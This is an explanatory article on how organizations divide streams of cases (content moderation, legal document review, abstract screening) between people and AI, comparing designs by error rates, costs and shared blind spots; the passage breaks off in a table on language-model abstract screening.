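# Workflow designs for dividing labor between people and AI systems

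## The ways to divide a stream of cases between people and AI

Many organizations judge long streams of similar cases. A screening program reads scans, a law firm searches documents for evidence, a platform checks posts against its rules, and a support desk answers customers. AI systems can now do much of this judging. An organization that uses one has to decide which cases the AI handles alone, which go to people, who looks first, and whose answer counts if the two differ. Together, these decisions form a workflow design. Two organizations with the same AI system can have different workloads and make different mistakes because their workflows differ.

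Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says that most of the posts users report are simple because they plainly break the rules or plainly don't. It says people review the ones where the sentiment is unclear or the meaning depends on context. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer gets a queue of posts to judge one by one. For example, a user might report the comment "We're going to murder you on Saturday," left under a rival football club's photo, and an AI system might score it 0.7, where 1 means a certain threat. Any football fan would leave the comment up, but whether it stays up depends partly on how the platform divides the work between people and AI.

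### Five designs

The designs differ in who judges first, which cases a person never sees, whether the person sees the AI's answer, and whose answer stands when the two disagree.

In a first-pass filter, the AI judges every case and sets some aside, and people read only the rest. The platform might let the AI close every report it scores below 0.1. The football comment, at 0.7, reaches a reviewer, who leaves it up. No person sees the closed reports, so the AI's decisions on them stand by default. A filter can also act on high scores. Meta (2020) announced that its automated systems would review content first for all types of violation, and would remove more posts automatically where a violation was extremely likely.

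A second reader is an AI that judges a case that a person also judges. It may replace a second human reader or be added to the existing human readers. Either way, a person sees every post. The reviewer might see the AI's 0.7 next to the comment from the start, or only after recording their own answer. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez et al., 2025) reviewed 105 studies of AI-assisted decisions and found 131 distinct sequences of steps. In 67 of these sequences, the AI's answer appeared together with the case, and in 28 it appeared after the person had made a first judgment. These counts describe what researchers test, which may differ from what organizations use, and 39 of the 105 studies used a simulated AI. The reviewer usually makes the final decision. Where the AI counts as a full reader, a disagreement can instead go to arbitration, where another person settles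 the case.

With parallel independent judgments, the person and the AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answer, and a fixed rule combines their answers. Suppose the AI counts any score above 0.5 as a threat. A rule that removes a comment if either the person or the AI judges it a threat takes the football comment down, while a rule that requires both to agree leaves it up. The first rule catches more real threats than the second but also removes more harmless comments.

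Finer rules use the AI's score. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe one based on Bayes' rule. It multiplies the AI's probability for each possible truth by how often this reviewer gives their current answer when that is the truth, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the 0.7 really means a 70% chance of a violation, and the reviewer says "allowed" for about 90% of allowed posts and, by mistake, about 20% of violating ones. When the reviewer says "allowed" here, the products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for a violation and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for no violation, so the chance of a violation drops from 70% to 0.14/0.41, or about 34%. The calculation assumes that, given the truth, the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's, which is doubtful if both misread the same slang.

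This design seems to be rare in research on AI-assisted decisions. Gomez and colleagues mention one study that averaged independent answers from a person and an AI. But the design has been used in practice. Nalisnick and colleagues point to a project that found supernovae by combining the classifications of volunteers with those of a neural network.

In review of flagged outputs, people check only the cases or AI outputs that a system has marked as suspect, risky or uncertain. For example, the AI might flag reports that score between 0.4 and 0.8 and decide the rest by itself. The football comment falls in that range, so a reviewer decides it.

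In drafting and editing, the AI produces a piece of work and a person corrects and approves it. Here, the AI could draft a notice telling the comment's author that the platform removed the comment for threatening violence. The reviewer could then read the comment, throw the draft away and close the report. Hospitals use the same arrangement for paperwork. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) cites fieldwork in which specialists who check the codes in patients' records treated the AI's suggested codes as a "rough draft" and carried full responsibility for the result.

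| Design | Who judges first | Cases a person never sees | Does the person see the AI's answer? | Whose answer stands on disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-pass filter | AI | Those the AI sets aside | Optional | The person's, on cases that get through |
| Second reader | Either, or both at once | None | Yes, at once or after a first judgment | The person's, or an arbiter's |
| Parallel independent judgments | Neither | None | No | Whatever the fixed rule gives |
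| Review of flagged outputs | AI | All unflagged cases | Usually | The reviewer's, on flagged cases |
| Drafting and editing | AI | None | Always | The person's |

Two of the columns need qualification. Under a filter or a flagging system, a reviewer who never sees a score still knows that the AI didn't clear the case, which is a hint. The last column shows only formal authority. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, distinguish between performing an activity, having the authority to turn its result into a decision, and influencing that decision. Whoever controls which options and evidence reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without any right to approve it. They count human approval as real only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and override the recommendation, so a reviewer with four seconds per post has only formal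 authority.

### Filtering, flagging and reordering

In both filtering and flagging, the AI goes through every report and people read only what it passes on. The designs differ in how suspect or uncertain the AI must find a report before passing it on. A filter usually has a low threshold, so the AI sets aside only the reports it is nearly sure about, and people might still read 7,000 of a day's 10,000 reports. Flagging has a high threshold, and people might read 300.

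The other difference is what happens to the unread cases. A filter typically drops them, so the law firm never opens the document and the platform closes the report. Under flagging, the unread outputs usually take effect, as when posts come down or replies go out to customers. Some errors under flagging therefore harm someone who can complain, whereas a document that nobody opened produces no complaint. To estimate the errors no one saw, people have to check an audit sample, which is a random sample of the cases that the AI handled alone.

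Some systems only change the order of the queue. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models radiology departments where radiologists first read the images that the AI marks as positive, in order of arrival, and then the rest. A radiologist still reads every image, but a positive image that the AI misses waits longer. Meta also ranks its queue of posts, by the severity of the possible harm, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break a rule.

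But reordering is only harmless in this way if somebody reaches the end of the queue. When cases come in faster than people can review them, nobody gets to the bottom, and the ranking becomes a filter with a cut-off that nobody chose. In its 2020 announcement, Meta said its teams would become less likely to review low-severity reports about posts that few people see.

### Routing

A routing rule sends each case either to automated handling or to a person; researchers also call this deferral or triage. Routing can work with any of the five designs, and a first-pass filter already contains a simple routing rule based on the AI's score. For example, the platform could send spam reports to the AI, threats in English to a reviewer with the AI as second reader, and anything in a language the AI handles badly to a reviewer alone. Similar rules can choose among people. Meta's *How technology helps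 prioritize review* describes matching posts to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise.

If all errors are equally serious, the ideal rule, according to Nalisnick and colleagues, is to give a case to the person whenever the person is more likely than the AI to be right about it. This rule is hard to apply because it requires estimating both probabilities for each case. The person's advantage often comes from information that the AI can't observe, such as the fact that two clubs play each other on Saturday. In practice, organizations tend to use cruder rules based on the AI's confidence.

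Coverage is the share of cases that the AI handles without a person. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, relayed a report by the news site Axios that AI did half of Meta's content review by June 2026 and would do more by the end of the year. That figure may differ from Meta's coverage, because AI can do half of the work on a case that a person also reads.

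### Other names, and an older question

The label "human in the loop" doesn't settle any of the four questions. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) uses it for an AI that does the task alone and passes only exceptions and low-confidence cases to a person, who may never see most cases. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) uses it for a workflow in which the AI does the first pass and a person validates every item.

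Official records don't always make the division of labor clear either. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, had two people and six language models classify the registry entries of 15 trials. The entries often left unclear whether the person or the AI judged first and how much people oversaw the AI. The classifiers agreed least about whether the AI's answer came after the person's and about whether people merely supervised the AI's actions. The consensus put 13 of the trials under "AI first", where the AI gives an output and a person then decides, but the trials were hand-picked, so this count is weak evidence about trials in general.

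Researchers group these workflows in their own ways, but most of their categories match the ones here. Nalisnick and colleagues describe three basic workflows: the AI assists a person who decides, a rule combines the person's answer with the AI's, or a rule delegates each case to one of them. Strong and colleagues sort healthcare systems into three groups: assistants or second readers, triage or task allocation, and "propose-and-verify" (drafting and editing). Of their 140 studies, 88 dealt with diagnosis and only 11 with administrative work and documentation, so there is far more healthcare evidence about AI that helps read scans than about AI that drafts. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) summarizes a catalogue of ten patterns by Pautasso and Xu, who classify them mainly by whether the person and the AI work in parallel or in sequence.

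Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long discussed how to divide work between the two. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included a list of eleven statements about which does what better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list. According to it, people are better at perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, among other things, and machines are better at routine repetition, fast response and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that a designer should give each function to whichever side does it better, but Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what machines might do in the future. Their caution was justified, because AI now perceives patterns when it reads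 a scan, a function they had assigned to people.

Later critics complained that the list fixes the division permanently, when the better performer may change from one situation to the next. Others objected to the idea of substituting a machine for a person, since the person's remaining job changes too. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, accepted this second objection. They distinguished gathering information, analyzing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out, and allowed each its own level of automation. In their terms, a second reader automates some of the analysis and leaves the decision to a person, while a first-pass filter also automates the decision for part of the stream.

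### The vocabulary of errors

Suppose users report 10,000 posts in a day, and 500 of them break the rules. An AI system marks 900 posts as violations, and 400 of those do break the rules.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive | A harmless case that the process treats as a violation | The football comment, if it comes down; 500 posts in all |
| False negative | A real violation that the process misses | A threat in slang that the AI doesn't recognize; 100 posts in all |
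| Sensitivity | The share of real violations that the process catches | 400 of 500, or 80% |
| Specificity | The share of harmless cases that the process leaves alone | 9,000 of 9,500, or about 95% |
| Precision | The share of marked cases that are real violations | 400 of 900, or about 44% |
| Prevalence | The share of all cases that are real violations | 500 of 10,000, or 5% |
| Threshold | The score at which the handling of a case changes | Remove at 0.9 and above, leave up below |
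| Calibration | Agreement between confidence scores and reality | Of the posts scored 90%, about 90% break the rules |

In medicine the "violation" is a disease, and in a lawsuit it is a relevant document. The word "recall" causes confusion between fields because document reviewers use it to mean sensitivity, while breast screening programs use it to mean calling women back for more tests. Using "sensitivity" for the first meaning and "callback rate" for the second avoids this.

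Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If only 50 of the 10,000 posts break the rules, the same AI, with the same sensitivity and specificity, catches 40 of them and raises about 524 false alarms, so precision falls from 44% to about 7%. The people who read the marked posts will feel that the system has become much worse, even though it hasn't changed.

Distinguishing the two kinds of error also helps in reading companies' claims. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes a statement from Meta that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules, and find 10% more real violations. The second figure measures sensitivity. The first probably measures wrongful removals, and so precision, but the statement doesn't define a mistake or give the human error rate. In the same article, Meta employees complain of wrongful removals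 and say that the AI has trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both accounts can be true, because Meta gave averages, and an average can improve while the results for one language get worse.

Calibration has the same catch, because it always holds relative to some way of grouping the cases. In Nalisnick and colleagues' definition, a system is calibrated if the probability it gives to a case equals the true share of violations in the group to which that case belongs:

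score(x) = P(violation | group(x))

If a platform checks calibration only across all posts together, a system that scored every reported post at 5% would pass, since 5% of the posts do break the rules, but its scores would be useless for sorting them. Checking smaller groups is a stricter test, because scores that match reality over all posts may still be far too high for one language or one kind of joke. A platform that applies a single threshold everywhere therefore needs to check calibration within each language as well as overall.

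## Measuring the present process and comparing designs on paper

An organization can estimate how each design would perform before it builds any of them. To do this, it needs to know how often people and the AI each catch positive cases and raise false alarms, how rare positive cases are, and what errors and reading time cost.

Most of these figures come from a random sample of recent cases. The sample has to be drawn from all cases, because complaints and appeals contain too many hard ones. Experts label every case without seeing what anyone else decided. Two ordinary reviewers then judge the same cases separately, at their normal pace, while someone records the hours. The AI also judges them without human help. This test is useful even if nobody plans to let the AI work alone, because if a design that includes people does worse than the AI by itself, the organization needs some other reason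 to pay for the people.

When positives are rare, measuring sensitivity precisely takes a large sample. If 2% of cases are positive, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 positives, and a reviewer who catches 17 of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere between about 64% and 95%. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalyzed a test on opioid industry documents in which a random sample of 1,000 contained only 73 relevant ones. Based on that sample, the estimated sensitivity of the established review process was 64%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 75%.

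Sampling some groups of cases more heavily than others reduces the number of labels needed. Omrani, Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Bar* (2024), tested GPT-4 on some 134,000 documents in a live lawsuit, where the senior lawyers would label only 500 to 600. The researchers grouped documents by what the first-level human reviewers and GPT-4 had decided, drew some from each group, and weighted the results by group size. They needed 547 labels. Cases that both the person and the AI rejected belong in the sample because they are the only place to find the errors the two share. The senior lawyers labeled 90 such documents and found three relevant ones. Scaled up to the whole group, that is roughly 1,050 relevant documents that both had missed.

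### How often people err

Researchers who write systematic reviews try to find every study on a question, and usually two people screen each abstract. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, compared individual screeners' decisions in 25 reviews at one US center with the final lists of included studies. About 10.8% of the decisions were wrong by this standard, and the rate ranged from 5.8% to 21.1% across medical fields. Some of these errors are harmless, because letting a doubtful abstract through for a full reading counts as an error if the study is later excluded. But the count also omits the worst errors, in which both screeners wrongly rejected an abstract, because those abstracts were dropped from the process.

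*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial that used abstracts from two published reviews as the standard and an online crowd as participants. Single screeners had a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 79.2%. Pairs had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 68.7%, so the second person caught most of the relevant studies the first had missed but added false alarms. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* lists earlier studies in which reviewers' sensitivity ranged from 47% to 90%.

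Lawyers seem to miss more. In the lawsuit Omrani and colleagues studied, first-level reviewers had a sensitivity of 55% and a precision of 91%, judged against the senior lawyers. In the opioid documents, first-level reviewers had a sensitivity of 66% and a precision of only 39%, judged against the expert. Much of the gap in precision probably comes from prevalence, since roughly 45% of the lawsuit documents were relevant, against 7% of the opioid documents. The senior lawyers could also see the first-level reviewers' decisions while labelling, which may have made them more likely to agree.

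Some of this is carelessness. According to *An Uncommon Task* (2022), senior lawyers who checked reviewers' labels in a 2009 research exercise were startled by "flagrant errors". But much of it is honest disagreement about what counts as relevant. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers mark relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marks relevant. In the studies they cite, overlap between different professionals ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. When one expert judged the same documents twice, the overlap between his own judgments was only 0.60 to 0.81.

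### Wrong labels

If experts disagree this much, some labels in the sample will be wrong and will distort the AI's score. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested GPT-5.6 Sol on statements from a database that labels each one true or false. The model agreed with 86.4% of the labels. The researchers then checked 20 of the apparent errors by hand. In 12 of them the label was wrong or the statement was ambiguous, and the other 8 were real mistakes by the model.

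The database isn't especially bad. When the same researchers checked 50 statements drawn at random, they disagreed with three labels and couldn't decide on three more, so 12% had a problem, compared with 60% of the AI's apparent errors. This gap is expected with a good AI, because if it gets most cases right, a large share of its disagreements with the labels will come from problems with the labels. If 8 in 20 of all its apparent errors were real, as in the 20 checked, its real error rate would be around 5% instead of almost 14%, though 20 cases are too few to rely on.

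The remedy is to have an expert recheck the cases where the AI or a reviewer disagrees with the label, and to put undecidable cases in a separate category. The expert should also recheck some cases where everyone agreed. Otherwise the corrections can only improve the AI's score, and cases where the AI matched a wrong label stay hidden.

### One stream of 10,000 cases

Suppose 200 of 10,000 cases are actually positive. A person has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and the AI has 90% for both. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the person is as likely to catch a positive case the AI missed as any other positive case.

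| Design | True positives caught | False alarms | Human reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 170 | 490 | 10,000 |
| AI alone | 180 | 980 | 0 |
| People read only what the AI flags | 153 | 49 | 1,160 |
| Either may flag | 197 | 1,421 | 10,000 |
| A second person settles disagreements | about 190 | about 118 | 11,416 |

When people read only the cases the AI flags, they get 180 true positives and 980 harmless cases. They recognize 85% of the true positives (153) and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless cases (49). A case counts as positive only if both the AI and the person say so. Having people judge every case in parallel with the AI under the same rule would give the same answers, but they would have to read 10,000 cases instead of 1,160.

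The "either" rule misses only the 3 cases that both miss (15% of the AI's 20 misses), but it produces the false alarms of both.

In the last design, the person and the AI disagree about 44 positives and 1,372 harmless cases. A second person, as accurate as the first, reads these 1,416 cases, catches about 37 of the positives and raises about 69 false alarms. The totals in the table also include the 153 positives and 49 false alarms on which the first person and the AI agreed. This row is probably too optimistic, because disputed cases tend to be hard. If the second person recognized only half of the disputed positives, the total number caught would fall from 190 to 175.

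Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.9 minutes per abstract for each screener, which can be used to convert reads into hours. At that speed, 10,000 reads take 150 hours, 1,160 take about 17, and 11,416 take about 171. The true saving from a filter is likely to be smaller, because the filter removes the easy cases that people used to dismiss in seconds.

### What each error costs

No design in the table is best on every count, so the choice depends on prices:

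total cost = misses × price of a miss + false alarms × price of a false alarm + reads × price of a read

If a read costs $1, a false alarm $5 and a miss $100, the cheapest design is to have people read only what the AI flags. It costs about $6,100, compared with $6,900 for the AI alone and $15,500 for a person alone. If a miss costs $1,000 instead, that design becomes the most expensive, at about $48,000, and the "either" rule is the cheapest, at about $20,000.

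People often resist putting a price on a missed cancer or threat, but they can work out the price at which their decision would change. Compared with the AI alone, the filter misses 27 more positives and saves about $3,500 in false alarms and reading combined, so it is worth having only if a miss costs less than about $130. An organization unsure whether a miss costs it $2,000 or $20,000 can therefore still rule out the filter.

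Another approach is to set a minimum sensitivity and choose the cheapest design that reaches it. US civil litigation works roughly this way. Parties have to weigh the completeness of a search against its cost and burden, and Omrani and colleagues put the generally acceptable sensitivity at 70% to 85%. The filter's sensitivity of 76.5% would meet a minimum of 70% but not one of 80%.

### Shared blind spots

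The independence assumption is convenient but usually wrong. If a person's errors were independent of the AI's, the person would catch 17 of the 20 positives that the AI misses. Suppose the person catches only 10 of them, because these cases are hard for people too. The person still catches 170 in all, so the other 160 are among the 180 that the AI catches. The "either" rule then catches 190 instead of 197, and the "both" rule, which the filter also follows, catches 160 instead of 153.

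In general, with *s* for sensitivity:

share caught by both = s(person) × s(AI) + c

share caught by either = s(person) + s(AI) − share caught by both

Here *c* is the covariance, which is zero if the errors are independent. In the example it is 0.035, or 7 of the 200 positives, so the "either" total is 7 lower and the "both" total 7 higher than they would be with independent errors. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes how to write both sensitivities in terms of the correlation between two tests among true positives. That correlation is about 0.33 here.

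| Design | Caught, independent errors | Caught, shared blind spots | Total cost if a miss costs $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 180 | 180 | $25,000 in both cases |
| People read only what the AI flags | 153 | 160 | $48,000, falling to $41,000 |
| Either may flag | 197 | 190 | $20,000, rising to $27,000 |
| A second person settles disagreements | about 190 | about 186 | $22,000, rising to $26,000 |

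When the person and the AI share blind spots, using the AI alone becomes the cheapest design by a small margin, even though neither is less accurate than before. A second opinion is worth paying for only because it catches what the other reader missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* likewise explains that if two medical tests depend positively on each other, the second is less sensitive among the people whom the first one cleared.

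People and the AI can also raise false alarms on the same cases, so the filter's higher count isn't a reason to welcome shared errors. If people wrongly confirm 10% of the AI's false alarms instead of 5%, the filter lets through 98 false alarms instead of 49.

Errors coincide mainly because some cases are hard for everyone. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) describe a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict. They also cite evidence that radiologists and AI find the same breast lesions difficult, and suggest that a model trained on medical texts may learn doctors' bad habits. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, an AI erred on 27% (6 of 22) of the abstracts that human screeners had disagreed about and on 17% of the rest, though the numbers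 are small. The pairs of human screeners studied by Gartlehner and colleagues missed 2.5% of relevant studies, compared with the 1.8% expected if their errors had been independent.

The overlap between people and current AI varies by task. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) had people and models answer 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement is factual or an AI agent's plan is unsafe. The errors of groups of three people had a correlation of 0.41 with those of a model. This is higher than the 0.33 in the example, although it covers all questions, not just true positives. Still, the people were right and the model was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. The study deliberately used tasks that models found hard, so people would have less to correct on an easier task.

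Two models made even more similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correlation is higher for accurate models and for models from the same developer. A second AI is therefore a weaker check on the first than its own accuracy suggests.

An organization has to measure how often the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases, using its own cases. Sellers of medical tests typically don't report how the results of different tests depend on each other, according to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, and an AI vendor can't know which cases a client's staff get wrong. The labelled sample already has the necessary data, and Amoei and colleagues propose sorting its cases into four groups: both right, only the person wrong, only the AI wrong, and both wrong. In their worked example, the person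 errs on 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the AI on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong on 1.5%, about 2.1 times as many.

They suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed a limit such as 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, and treating the audit as inconclusive if the margin of error spans that limit. They calculate that even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few organizations can label that many cases, so it is safer to assume shared blind spots when comparing designs.

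The reviewers in the sample must also work without seeing the AI's answers. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided groups correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that one model got wrong, compared with 20.6% for groups who had seen that model's suggested answers.

### Questions that narrow the choice

If misses do far more harm than false alarms, the candidates are the "either" rule and arbitration. If false alarms do more harm, as when a platform removes lawful posts, a design that requires the AI and a person to agree is better. A filter can't catch more than its human readers would catch by reading everything (170 here), unless they read better with fewer cases.

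The comparison depends on how rare positive cases are. If there were 20 in 10,000 instead of 200, the AI would still flag 1,016 cases, so people reading only the flagged cases would have almost as much to read, with only 18 positives to find.

The choice of design depends partly on how many reads the organization has time for. A team with time for 1,500 reads can't use the "either" rule or arbitration. A team with time for 5,000 could lower the AI's threshold so that it flags more cases, and move the filter closer to its limit of 170.

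In the example, the AI alone catches more than people do but raises twice as many false alarms, so whether it beats them depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. Where the AI does better on both, human review is worth its cost only if people correct enough of the AI's mistakes, and they may also overrule it when it is right. In the fact-checking task, Agarwal and colleagues predict 83.0% accuracy for people who decide after seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's answer, compared with 86.4% for the model alone.

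Finally, the law may require a human decision. If it does, the AI can't work alone, however well it scores, and a filter that closes cases that no person has read may also be unlawful.

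## Letting AI sort documents before people read them

In a US lawsuit, each side can ask the other to search its emails and files for documents relevant to the dispute. Researchers who write systematic reviews similarly have to find relevant studies among thousands of search results. People in both fields have used AI as a first-pass filter for over a decade and have published figures on how much it misses.

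### Technology-assisted review

Lawyers call this kind of filtering technology-assisted review. Ahmadia and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, describe the older version, in which the model finishes learning before the main review starts:

1. Lawyers who know the case label a seed set of documents as relevant or irrelevant. It usually combines a random sample with some documents they already know to be relevant.
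2. A model learns from these labels and scores every other document for how likely it is to be relevant.
3. The lawyers compare the scores with their own labels on a control set, a separate random sample that the model doesn't learn from. If the match is poor, they label more documents and train the model again.
4. The software ranks the whole collection by score. People read from the top down to a cut-off and discard the rest unread.

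Continuous active learning trains the model during the review. People read the documents that currently rank highest, the model learns from their decisions, and the software reranks the remaining documents. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that needs only a short query, a description of the topic or one relevant document to start. A model that has learned to recognize one kind of relevant document keeps ranking that kind highest. Some tools mix random documents into the queue to counter this weakness.

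This version has no cut-off fixed in advance, so the team needs a stopping rule. The team usually stops when few of the latest documents are relevant. If the last 1,000 contained five relevant ones, finding the next will probably take 200 reads or more, and the team can decide whether it is worth that much reading. But a low yield only means the model has run out of relevant documents it can identify, so the team should also sample the unread ones. Ahmadia and colleagues argue against stopping at a fixed sensitivity such as 75% or 80%, since a major patent case can justify more reading than a routine employment dispute.

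The best-known early evidence comes from TREC 2009, a research exercise in which teams searched a shared collection of 569,034 emails. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) found that two teams using technology-assisted methods did better than the official assessors would have done by reading every email. Although only 0.3% to 1.5% of the emails were relevant, depending on the topic, the teams' results ranged from 86.5% sensitivity with 67.3% precision to 69.2% sensitivity with 88.4% precision. The human assessors missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. Both teams were skilled, so an ordinary law firm might do worse with the same methods.

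Judges soon accepted the method. In February 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, the magistrate judge Andrew Peck cited studies of this kind when he approved computer-assisted review "in appropriate cases". The plaintiffs had objected that they couldn't tell whether the method was reliable, but a district judge upheld Peck's orders that April, according to *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* in 2015, Peck added that a party needs no permission to use the method, and that courts shouldn't hold it to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review.

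### Language models as the first reader

Lawyers can use a language model without a seed set. They write instructions like those they would give human reviewers, test them on a small sample, revise them, and then run the model on the whole collection.

Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, tested AI sorting on 1,600 documents from a closed regulatory matter. They used Relativity aiR, a commercial tool that ran on GPT-4o at the time. Its labels include relevant, borderline and not relevant. If the lawyers discard the borderline documents, sensitivity is 84% and precision is 85%. If they keep them, sensitivity rises to 96% and precision falls to 58%. GPT-4 had almost the same sensitivity and precision, 96% and 60%, in the lawsuit that Omrani and colleagues studied.

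These precision figures are inflated because about 35% of the sampled documents were relevant. In a collection where only 7% are relevant, as among the opioid documents, the same error rates would lower precision from 85% to about 44%.

Keeling's law firm, Redgrave, later ran the opioid test that Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed. The test compared the tool with a conventional review of the same 45,004 documents, in which 24 people used continuous active learning. In *Results Are In*, an article on the vendor's website, Keeling gives the AI a sensitivity of 88% and a precision of 29%, compared with 64% and 39% for the conventional review. The AI workflow took one lawyer about 18 hours, and the conventional review took 1,123 hours.

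The saving in hours is very large, but Cormack and Grossman point out that the comparison of sensitivity isn't fair. In the conventional review, a document counted as relevant only if the software selected it and a junior reviewer agreed, whereas the AI's answers counted without a human check. The reviewers recognized only about two-thirds of the relevant documents, so sensitivity couldn't have been much higher than that with any tool. If the reviewers make the final decision in both workflows, sensitivity is 64% with the older tool and 59.5% with the AI. If the software makes it in both, the older tool reaches 97%, but only by treating three-quarters of the collection as relevant.

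Cormack and Grossman, who developed continuous active learning and so have a stake in the question, also trained an older kind of model on 2,000 of the junior reviewers' labels. It was about as accurate as the AI. At the team's pace, producing those labels would take roughly 50 to 65 hours, which is more than 18 hours but far less than 1,123. Most of the saving therefore comes from people no longer reading everything the software puts forward, which older software also makes possible.

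The standard of comparison, one expert's labels on a random sample, was also imperfect. Redgrave later showed him the AI's reasoning on 151 documents he had marked irrelevant, and he changed his mind about ten. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron calculates that the expert had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents (10 of 83), unless he was wrongly persuaded by the AI's reasoning in some cases. Nobody tested whether that reasoning would also have changed his mind about documents he had marked relevant.

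Prices are harder to compare than hours. When Cormack and Grossman asked Relativity what it charges for use beyond the subscription's allowance, the company declined to say. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both AI review and on-site review by lawyers put AI in a lower price band per document. That saving shrinks, and may disappear, if people recheck all of the AI's decisions, if the tool can't read many of the files, or if the two sides spend months arguing about the method.

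### What courts accept

In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* noted that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant. That changed on June 30, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled in Schulte v. LinkedIn. LinkedIn had filtered its files with 25 search strings and let the AI tool Relativity aiR make the final decision on which results were relevant, while people checked samples. The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to run the AI on all the files, without searching them first. They also wanted performance figures, including an estimate of how many relevant documents the AI had discarded.

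Beeler refused both requests. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, explain that she treated the tool as another form of technology-assisted review. The plaintiffs needed evidence of a specific deficiency to get the figures, but they had pointed only to the size of the set, 204,444 documents.

The ruling has limited value as precedent. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls it the first federal decision to accept AI for final decisions on relevance, but adds that the plaintiffs hadn't contested that use. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that it doesn't bind other courts. The ruling also puts the other side in a difficult position, because it is hard to get evidence of missing documents without the figures.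 One way to avoid this problem is to agree on disclosure beforehand. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) describes James v. Cerebras Systems, in which the parties agreed to share their prompts, validation figures and discard-pile error rates.

Professional rules make the lawyer responsible for ensuring that the search was reasonable, whatever tool ran it. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, a standard in place since 2012. California has passed a law on lawyers' use of generative AI, Senate Bill 574, which takes effect in January 2027. Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) links the law to duties such as protecting client information and verifying AI output.

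### Screening abstracts for systematic reviews

A systematic review starts with a broad search of research databases. People then screen the titles and abstracts, discard those that clearly don't fit, and read the full text of the rest. Few records qualify. In five reviews on which researchers tested language models, 20 to 70 studies qualified out of 485 to 3,966 records.

Older screening software works much like technology-assisted review. A classifier learns from records that people have labelled, scores new ones, and discards those below a threshold. A classifier for a new topic has to learn from the current team's decisions, but one for a task that comes up in many reviews can learn from earlier reviews. Cochrane, an international organization that publishes reviews of health research, has used such a classifier to discard records very unlikely to describe a randomized trial.

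Language models don't need this training either, because the team can give them the review's selection criteria. The results below come from three studies. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* covers the five reviews just mentioned. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* covers a continually updated review of treatments for anhedonia (a loss of pleasure). *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports tests of 515 prompts with three models on four reviews.

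| Model or prompt | Sensitivity | Work saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, five reviews | 90% to 100% | 65% to 97% of screening |
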